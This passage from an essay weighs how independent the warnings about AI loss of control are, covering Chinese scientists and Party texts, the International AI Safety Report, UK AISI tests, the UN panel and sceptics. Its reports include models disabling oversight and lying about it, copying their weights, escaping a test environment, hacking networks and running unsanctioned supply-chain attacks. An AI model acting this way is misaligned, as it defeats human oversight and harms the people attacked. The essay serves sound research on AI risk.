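The other side of the dilemma matters most for critics such as Gebru, who object to the field's framing. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest included work on whether a system would accept correction. The search mainly covered peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, so it undercounts research on the classic model. Still, many people evidently work on making AI safe without framing the problem as one of extinction.

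### Rediscovery or copying

More than one person can discover a sound argument independently. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population, so a partly shared source does not rule out separate thinking. Instrumental convergence is also a short argument, which makes it easier to rediscover. If researchers who had never encountered it had a 0.3 probability of producing it, rather than 0.05, the 92% in the example would fall to 67%, and the detailed account would be no better a sign of exposure than the broad conclusion.

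There is some evidence that people can easily think of this scenario. Kasirzadeh notes that Russell and Norvig's textbook attributes a similar one to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. In it, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. But the leading AI textbook therefore contained the idea by 2010, so Hinton or anyone else in the field could have learned it there without reading Bostrom. In that case they would share a source that did not depend on EA-linked money.

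People can also make the same mistake independently. Gamblers everywhere come to believe, without being taught, that a run of losses makes a win more likely. Goertzel suspects that instrumental convergence seems plausible because people imagine machines to be like themselves. If so, many people would arrive at the argument independently and all be wrong.

Two people are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary example independently, so a shared example can suggest that an argument was borrowed. Bengio's comparison with gorillas came from Russell, whereas Hinton talks about Putin, Machiavelli and a baby that controls its mother. Hinton's different examples are mild evidence that he thought the argument through, although people often illustrate a borrowed idea with examples of their own. A note or lecture from before he encountered the literature on AI risk would be much stronger evidence.

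People who have checked an argument tend to amend it. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examined the proposed subgoals one at a time and found only some plausible. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control its successor's goals. Hinton's brief remarks about control include no such amendments, so readers cannot tell from them how closely he examined the argument.

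An experiment could replace the invented probabilities with measured ones. Researchers could ask computer science students who have never read about AI risk what a very capable machine with a harmless goal would do, and count how many mention self-protection or gaining resources unprompted. Field's survey comes close. Half the respondents expected such drives, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence". But the statement they rated already contained the idea, so they didn't have to think of it themselves.

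## Chinese scientists and officials on loss of control

Defenders of the convergence argument often cite China, where laboratories and ministries do not depend on EA-linked money. Logogram's blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three leading researchers who have discussed those risks for years, mostly in Chinese and often at conferences with no foreigners present. According to the post, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken was wrong when he told a US congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China.

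The audience and co-signatories matter when judging such statements. A speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience is unlikely to be an attempt to reassure or impress foreigners. A joint statement with Bengio and Hinton partly reflects the views of Bengio and Hinton.

### What scientists told Chinese readers

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one, and thought machines could run on devices faster than neurons, work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. Open Philanthropy's money can hardly explain an essay this early. But Huang was hopeful. He expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people, and conceded only that "whether we'll encounter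 angels or devils remains to be seen". He also closed with a line from Turing, so he was not thinking in isolation.

Six years later, Huang and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AGI and how to counter them. One of them, Gao Wen, directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that nobody can control. Logogram finds that the list roughly matches an earlier Western one, and that much of the paper is confused. In one passage, the seven call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give machines human values, but in the next paragraph they call it extremely difficult and conclude that only emulating a whole brain would work.

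The confusion is mild evidence that they reached their view independently, because people copying a finished argument would probably have reproduced it more clearly. It is also a reason to give their agreement less weight, since they don't seem to have tested the argument very hard.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, came to the subject of losing control of AI through the defects of neural networks. In a 2022 speech, he recalled that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". This is closer to Marcus's worry about unreliable machines than to Bostrom's about capable ones. Zhang Bo has also said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that intelligent machines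 cannot be completely obedient because intelligence requires some freedom. Wiener had the same doubt in 1960, and Zhang Bo may have reached it independently. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger, though not one that critics of effective altruism have in mind.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a clearer case of borrowing. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, forming a diagonal line on a graph. He presented it soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph, which Logogram suspects influenced him. A paper setting out the law adapts Pearl's work on causation and includes an idea similar to Russell's, that a system should keep revising its understanding of human values. Zhou seems sincere, since his laboratory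 does much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. But his agreement with Western safety researchers was fairly predictable.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped write the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which encourage research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The same year, a government committee led by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, issued national principles that call more vaguely for anticipating risks from more advanced AI. Both men were therefore thinking about the subject before ChatGPT, but neither document predicts catastrophe.

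### The international dialogues and the *Science* paper

The warnings became blunter in 2023, and many were joint or international. Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who moved to Tsinghua, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction that May. In July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Huang had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, although he later said the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. In July 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, called AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

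Many of these people met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first with Bengio and Russell, in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval and that no system should unduly increase its own power. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

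EA-linked donors supported some of the people who brought the scientists together. FAR AI, a Californian safety organisation that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, helped to run the early dialogues, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs them now, grew out of FAR AI. This doesn't mean that the donors paid the Chinese participants or changed their minds, and Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang would not have convened such a meeting unless they already took the subject seriously.

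The same circle published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in *Science* in May 2024. It is a revised version of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the 2023 paper that Hinton, Bengio and Russell co-wrote. The *Science* version has 25 authors, including Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue, as well as Mindermann and Krueger, two of the safety researchers whom Bengio thanked for help with his August 2023 essay. Someone who cites Bengio, Hinton and Yao as three authorities, and then the *Science* paper and the Beijing red lines as two more, counts the same people several times.

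The endorsements from Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue are the least independent, because their most detailed accounts of loss of control are texts they negotiated with Western colleagues. Those from Huang and Zeng are more independent, since both had written or helped write work on superintelligence years earlier. Gao's main contribution is the 2021 paper, which predates the dialogues.

Yao's signature still has some value as evidence. He is one of the world's leading theorists of computation, is well able to spot a bad argument, and could have declined to sign. He resembles the partly critical reader in the earlier calculation, whose agreement added something even though the idea came from someone else. But both he and Zhou have been exposed to Western influence. Yao taught at American universities for decades before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and Zhou spent more than ten years at IBM in the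 United States.

### The government's safety frameworks

Chinese officials addressed loss of control in September 2024, in an AI safety framework issued under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework raised the possibility of future AI obtaining external resources by itself, replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power, and so competing with people for control. The article also describes the expanded version of September 2025, in which the scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. That version added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later said was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

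Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, in both Chinese and English. It describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

It is easier to read too much into other official statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", but a leader could say that about almost any powerful technology. Guidelines for AI agents that the regulator issued with other agencies in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the phrase probably refers to malfunction rather than a takeover. An American opinion piece, RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), cites a 2024 Central Committee report that lists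 AI with biohazards and natural disasters, but calling AI a public danger is a much weaker claim than saying it could end humanity.

The frameworks are more specific, which makes it possible to compare them with earlier accounts in English:

| What the AI does | Omohundro, 2007 | *Managing AI Risks*, 2023 | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Chinese framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires resources | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
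| Copies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, as something to forbid | Yes |
| Seeks power over people | Mainly as a result of seeking resources | Yes, by influencing decision-makers | Yes, as something to forbid | Yes |
| Becomes self-aware | Not part of the argument | Not part of the argument | Not listed | Yes |

Three of the four items had appeared in a paper that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue co-wrote less than a year before the framework. The paper also exists in Chinese, and Xue led the government's expert committee on AI governance, so its ideas could easily have reached the framework's writers. This evidence is circumstantial, and the writers could have found the same items in many other places. Still, anyone who had read the English literature could have predicted most of the scenario, so by Barnett's test it is weak as a separate confirmation.

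Self-awareness, the fourth item, is the exception, because in the classic threat model a machine needs goals and the ability to plan but need not be conscious. Huang and Gao's 2021 paper, however, treats uncontrollable consciousness as one of three main dangers, and Zhang Bo has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", though Logogram thinks he means something like long-term goals and strategic planning. This suggests that the framework also drew on a Chinese discussion, or on science fiction, and was not simply translated from a Western list.

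Party media cite Western sources more openly. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model library Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an essay about who should take the blame if AI escapes control. It explains the incident with Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that covers the Earth in paperclips. It also cites Musk's warnings and Hinton's 10–20%, but gives that figure as the probability of a complete loss of control, not of human extinction. The essay includes the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The newspaper *Global Times* also relayed an Axios report about three worried Anthropic researchers, which Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translated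 back into English.

Zhong adds to the borrowed argument that an AI could combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined, even if everything people tell it is harmless and each of its actions looks harmless. The Hugging Face incident is a real example. Because anyone can examine it, it is better evidence than another quotation from Hinton, and it may persuade people who have no interest in Bostrom.

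### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the journal published a stronger warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing 2026), an essay on the practical difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

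The passage is a single sentence in a long essay. It follows a discussion of deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and precedes a complaint that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing does not call for slower development, and proposes that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This suggests that Qing probably does not believe human survival is in immediate danger.

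The translation is also uncertain. Qing writes 智能爆发, which jacquesthibs says some Chinese readers take more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The usual Chinese term for Good's intelligence explosion, 智能爆炸, uses the word for a literal explosion. But Qing mentions AI developing unexpected goals during the process, so the sentence resembles the classic threat model under either translation.

The official texts are not all separate opinions, because some repeat the same wording. Qing and Zhong share a long passage, almost word for word, about laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It ends with the phrase about human control that Xi used in July, and both probably took it from his speech or from guidance based on it. Eleven days after Qing's essay, the journal's website republished the essay's section on challenges, including the sentence about human survival, as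 a separate article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The position these three articles share may come from a single decision. They are good evidence that the Party now permits people to discuss existential risk, but they reveal little about how many people in the Party believe in it.

### Why a government might exaggerate or dismiss the risk

Beijing has political and diplomatic reasons to talk about loss of control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the Communist Party worries most about its own control of political life. On this reading, "keeping AI under human control" appeals to the Party partly because it justifies controlling AI companies and their users. The concern also serves Chinese diplomacy. Qing presents the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as part of the answer and criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive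 clubs. Zhong blames the Hugging Face break-in on American policy that pays little attention to safety. When China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about dangerous models in September 2026, his examples were American models that could threaten Chinese infrastructure.

The Party's wish for control explains Xi's slogan better than it explains the detailed scenario in the 2024 framework, in which software copies itself and competes with humanity. A government that wanted an excuse to censor chatbots would not need such a scenario. It could talk about rumours and fraud, as Chinese regulators often do.

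China also has strong reasons to dismiss the risk. It is trying to catch up with the United States, and a general slowdown could leave it behind. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has called some American warnings "fearmongering". When Anthropic called for a slower pace, the *Global Times* described it as a "Cold War" tactic. Beijing's own safety frameworks nonetheless include the same danger, which is an awkward admission for a government that suspects its rival of exaggerating it for advantage. The frameworks are therefore better evidence of real concern than they would be if China had only reasons to raise the alarm.

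But acknowledging the risk has so far committed China to little. Chatham House concludes that an enforceable agreement would be very difficult because China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has little incentive to sign one either. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The frameworks are consistent with this, since governments also plan for disasters they consider unlikely, such as asteroid strikes.

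### How freely experts can speak

The scientists are independent of donors, but the state can still influence what they say. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have asked them to promote. When the leadership has not settled on a view, however, experts have considerable room to say what they think, and Logogram treats what they choose to say then as some indication of their real opinions.

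Huang's 2015 essay, his paper with Gao, and Zhang Bo's 2022 speech all came before officials adopted the loss-of-control scenario, so Huang, Gao and Zhang were probably not following an official line. A scientist who warns about losing human control after Xi's July 2026 speech may be sincere, but might well have said the same thing without believing it.

The pressure can also keep people from voicing concern. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, imagines how AI might change society. He briefly describes communism as one possible future, then stops because "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". Someone this careful about praising communism might be even more careful about discussing a catastrophe. Puel notes that Chinese technology executives stayed quiet in September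 2026 while Western ones called for a slowdown. The Chinese executives may have disagreed, or they may only have thought it safer not to comment.

### Chinese doubts

Liu himself fears that a few companies, above all Anthropic, will control the most advanced AI while everyone else has to use weaker systems. He wants frontier AI to be cheap and open to all. Many people worried about loss of control recommend nearly the opposite, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

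Others doubt that the danger is close. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel it. He could be right about why the worry is weaker in China, but speeding up is an odd response to a danger. The scholar Jiang Yuhao, in an essay summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argues that current models can only handle tasks that people can put into explicit rules, and that heavy spending on AI has not made most industries more productive. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, has compared AGI's importance with that of China's atomic bomb and satellite programme to argue that the country should hurry.

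None of these directly refutes instrumental convergence. Jiang's argument is mostly about economics, and a machine could be dangerous without raising productivity figures. The argument also looks outdated, since AI systems were already settling famous mathematical problems when it appeared. A few names are also not enough to establish how common such doubts are among Chinese AI researchers. A scientist who thinks the whole scenario is absurd now has some reason to keep quiet, because Xi and *Qiushi* have both endorsed a version of the concern.

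Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, from robots that learn in the physical world, rather than from software that rapidly rewrites itself. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes this alongside Sheehan's view that American safety circles interpret every new development with AGI in mind, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that preconception. If Sheehan is right, alarm from China's leaders would be more informative than alarm from people who had long expected the worst.

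The contrast is fading, however. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Chinese firms now seem to expect AGI but not superintelligence. Chorzempa adds that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. If they adopt American solutions, they will probably also adopt the American description of the problem.

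## Government scientific assessments

Beijing's safety frameworks are official positions, written to guide companies and regulators. Other governments have commissioned scientific assessments, which set out evidence and sometimes experts' disagreements about it. Such an assessment could be better evidence than another famous scientist's signature. Public funding would address the charge that donors paid for the conclusion, and formal review would give sceptics a chance to remove weak arguments. A government may also be able to test models that outsiders cannot access. But officials have to recruit AI safety experts from a small field, much of which developed with the help of EA-linked grants.

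### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known assessment came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments there asked for a report on the science, which appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. At the same summit, 28 countries signed the declaration that AI Governance & Safety Canada cites in its rebuttal. Because the declaration and the report came out of the same meeting, they are not fully separate confirmations.

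According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its team of more than 30 writers summarises existing research and has full discretion over the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the text does not necessarily represent the view of any government, so it is a mistake to cite it as a finding by 30 governments. Bengio, the chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report.

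According to the 2026 edition, loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving their overseers, carrying out long plans and copying themselves. The systems would also need a tendency to use that ability harmfully, either because someone told them to or because training gave them unintended goals. People would also have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, such as in a power grid. This account is more cautious than the classic threat model, because it treats a harmful tendency as something to investigate rather than as a consequence of having goals.

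Most of the evidence came from laboratories. A model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In the same study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. But they lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The assessment concluded that no current system could cause loss of control.

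The report found no consensus on how likely the full loss-of-control scenario is. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The January 2025 edition described much the same split, including a middle group who thought the risk modest but severe enough to deserve attention. The report therefore shows that a broad group of experts thought loss of control deserved a chapter, not that governments' experts have confirmed an existential risk. Even the decision to include that chapter was partly due to the summit, since the Bletchley declaration had already named "issues of control" as a concern.

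News coverage can make the assessment sound more definite than it is. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported that the first edition "pushed for tighter regulations". The series makes no policy recommendations, though Bengio gave his own warning when he presented it in Paris.

### Who wrote it

Bengio chaired the Safety Report, so citing both him and the report partly counts the same opinion twice. The same is true of Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who are all senior advisers to the report, and of Mindermann, who was scientific adviser to the chair.

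A reader who knew Bengio's opinions could have predicted a chapter on loss of control, but not necessarily that it would include the case against the danger. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are Princeton colleagues who are both sceptical of loss-of-control scenarios. Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, is also a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it more likely that the sceptical position received a fair hearing, but it does not mean that they share Bengio's concern.

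Other contributors have closer ties to effective altruism, although more than half of the 33 writers who worked under Bengio are at universities or public research institutes. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, has written for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement. Tom Davidson, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, and Rose Hadshar are both at Forethought, a research group that MacAskill helped to found. Three more writers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, all of which have received Open Philanthropy grants. EA-linked money evidently helped to train or employ part of the team. It is harder to argue that the money determined the conclusion, since these writers were a minority and the conclusion was that experts disagree.

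Influence is more plausible in the choice of subject, which is Gebru's complaint. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because a new United Nations panel was going to study the broader questions. Its chapter on loss of control also excludes the possibility that people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative hypothesis concerns such gradual harms, was one of the writers, so the team knew of the alternative.

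### What the AI Security Institute has measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produces its own evidence by testing leading AI models. It began doing so in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has tested some models before release. Testing can reveal things that no expert has yet written down, which a literature review cannot do.

For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security and deliberately left no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. The testers had turned off the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, the Safety Report's description of AI agents as failing on longer tasks was out of date after only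 ten months.

Other tests looked at what models do without permission. In simulations, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, invented identities and slipped malicious code into open-source software projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The simulations involved no real systems, but in a separate incident during a routine cyber test, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unapproved supply-chain attack.

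These results bear on different steps of the argument for catastrophe, and each leaves other steps untested:

| Result | What it measures | What a catastrophe would also require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | Ability to hack a well-built network when told to | A harmful aim, success against active defenders and lasting control |
| GPT-6 Astra attacks software projects in 29.2% of simulations | Tendency to take forbidden actions in artificial settings | The same tendency in real settings, on a far larger scale |
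| Agents act against real people and organisations during a test | Evidence that forbidden actions can reach the outside world | Persistence after people notice and intervene |
| Models complete some steps of self-replication in 2025 | Separate skills needed to copy themselves | All the steps in sequence, and a reason to take them |

The institute draws the same distinction when discussing RepliBench, its test of the skills needed for self-replication. In 2025 the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself successfully or would try to do so unprompted. These measurements don't give a probability of human extinction, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control because AI systems supposedly only do as they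 are told.

AISI tests for self-replication, deliberate underperformance and sabotage because safety researchers had predicted these dangers. Another institute might have spent the same money measuring discrimination in welfare software. But the predictions could have failed, and some did. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that by the end of 2025 the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or to underperform on purpose. A body that only wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to publish this finding.

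### Staff and advisers in London and Washington

In early 2024 AISI announced that it had recruited leaders "from DeepMind and Oxford". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board of the government taskforce that became AISI. Christiano is an influential AI alignment researcher whose organisation had received Open Philanthropy money. The board also included the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, so its members did not all come from AI safety circles.

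Brownell also reports that most of the organisations behind the Bletchley summit had links to effective altruism. If so, the movement may have helped put loss of control on the Safety Report's agenda too. But a link can be anything from a large grant to a former job, and the governments that signed the declaration had their own advisers. The backgrounds of AISI's staff are a good reason to ask why they chose particular tests, but a much weaker reason to doubt the results, such as a model breaking into a network in all 12 of its attempts.

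Evidence of donor influence is more direct in Washington. Brownell found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the Senate and government departments. Politico journalist Brendan Bordelon, quoted in VentureBeat, described "a small army" of effective altruists who were dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration" when speaking to Bordelon. Members of Congress also raised concerns about a possible AI research partnership between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, has longstanding ties to effective altruism and, until the end of 2023, was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

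Open Philanthropy did not respond to Brownell. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, and invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, saying the organisation "is not set up to do that". His criticism is some evidence that RAND staff can disagree with the movement, but one critic can't show how much the movement influences RAND's other work. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, denied that anyone was duping American officials.

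Pentagon engineers may have studied AI failures for years while donors paid for many of the people advising senators about extinction. A warning from an office that employs a donor-funded adviser should not count as independent confirmation until someone has checked who drafted it.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has funding that is more independent of effective altruism (EA). The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain supported its work, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. None of these donors is linked to EA in a way that matters for the convergence argument. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from every region and include specialists in language, health and children's safety.

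The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, four months after the panel first met. It warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also discusses farming, schooling, jobs and the many languages that AI systems handle badly.

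However, Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and several more contributed to it, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, and it cites the Safety Report repeatedly. To support its statement that methods of control are underdeveloped, it cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A 2015 paper can't establish what methods existed in 2026. The statement may well be true, and AISI's incident is better evidence for it, but the paper cited belongs to the same literature that the UN seemed to be confirming independently.

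Loss of control was also on the agenda before the panel had reviewed anything. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* urged the UN to include it. SpaceDaily reports that in February 2026, before the panel first met, Secretary-General António Guterres said its aim was to "make human control a technical reality". Guterres also called for "less hype, less fear", so he was not telling the panel to predict disaster.

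Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for publishing no declarations of members' interests. They also object that it presents a "smoothed broad consensus" although the UN asked it to document disagreements, and that its emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some of its best-known members. They do not allege bad faith, and Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating such a panel. Their point about disagreement matters most to an outsider. The Safety Report records that some experts find loss of control implausible, whereas the UN panel reports broad agreement among 40 people without showing who doubted what.

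### French and American assessments

The French government's AI commission was less concerned. Its 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and mainly called for investment. Its members included LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. The members had few visible ties to effective altruism, but some worked for companies that stood to gain from investment and light regulation. The commission disagreed with more pessimistic assessments on the basis of hearings and its members' expertise, without testing AI systems, so its report doesn't provide evidence against them.

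The strongest American warning also came from outside EA-linked funding. In 2024 Gladstone AI, the company Beall helped to found, completed a report for the State Department which said that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". According to TIME, its writers interviewed more than 200 people, including government staff and employees of leading AI companies, and the State Department did not adopt their views. One of the writers, Edouard Harris, had earlier published research on instrumental convergence on the Alignment Forum, a website closely connected to LessWrong. Gladstone's funding was therefore independent of effective altruism, but at least one of the report's writers already knew the related literature on AI risk. The interviews are useful evidence of what people inside the companies feared, but they can't show whether those people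 had formed their fears independently of one another.

The US National Academies' 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* addressed a narrower question and answered it more firmly, concluding that existing biological AI tools could not design a new virus from scratch. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used an AI model to design working viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a known virus, and the results were not human pathogens, but the work made the report's conclusion less reassuring. Official assessments can become too reassuring or too alarming as evidence changes, and specific claims make it possible to notice when this happens.

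### New evidence, review or repetition

Readers of a new official warning can ask whether the body behind it produced evidence, reviewed existing research or repeated what experts had told it. After the Bletchley summit, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told Brownell's newspaper that "everyone acknowledged" AI's potential existential risk there. He was reporting what others had said, so his statement adds almost nothing to theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk in its research agenda. Listing it shows that the contributors want the risk assessed, but is not a finding about how large the risk is.

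The question is best asked about each claim separately, because one document can contain all three kinds. For a review, it is worth checking who took part and whether they recorded the opposing case. For new evidence, it is mainly worth checking which step of the argument it tests. AISI's experiments deserve more weight than another review chaired by Bengio, but they concern what AI systems can do and what they sometimes do without permission. The official warnings that mention extinction still rely on reviews, interviews and expert judgment.

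## Leading researchers who reject the concern

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, and is the only one of the three not deeply worried about AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Sutton, who shared the 2024 award, also rejects the warnings.

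Sceptics of AI existential risk reject different claims. Only some deny the risk outright, because they find the scenarios implausible. Others think that engineers can make AI safe, that the danger is far off, or that present harms deserve attention instead. Sutton thinks it would be acceptable for AI to succeed humanity.

### Are the scenarios plausible?

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research team Google Brain, once sought out people who feared AI could cause human extinction and asked how it would happen. Some described a bad actor using AI to build a bioweapon. Others thought AI might drive humans to extinction without noticing, as humans have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng calls these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He says they amount to "it could happen", which he can no more disprove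 than the idea that radio waves from Earth will lead aliens to wipe us out.

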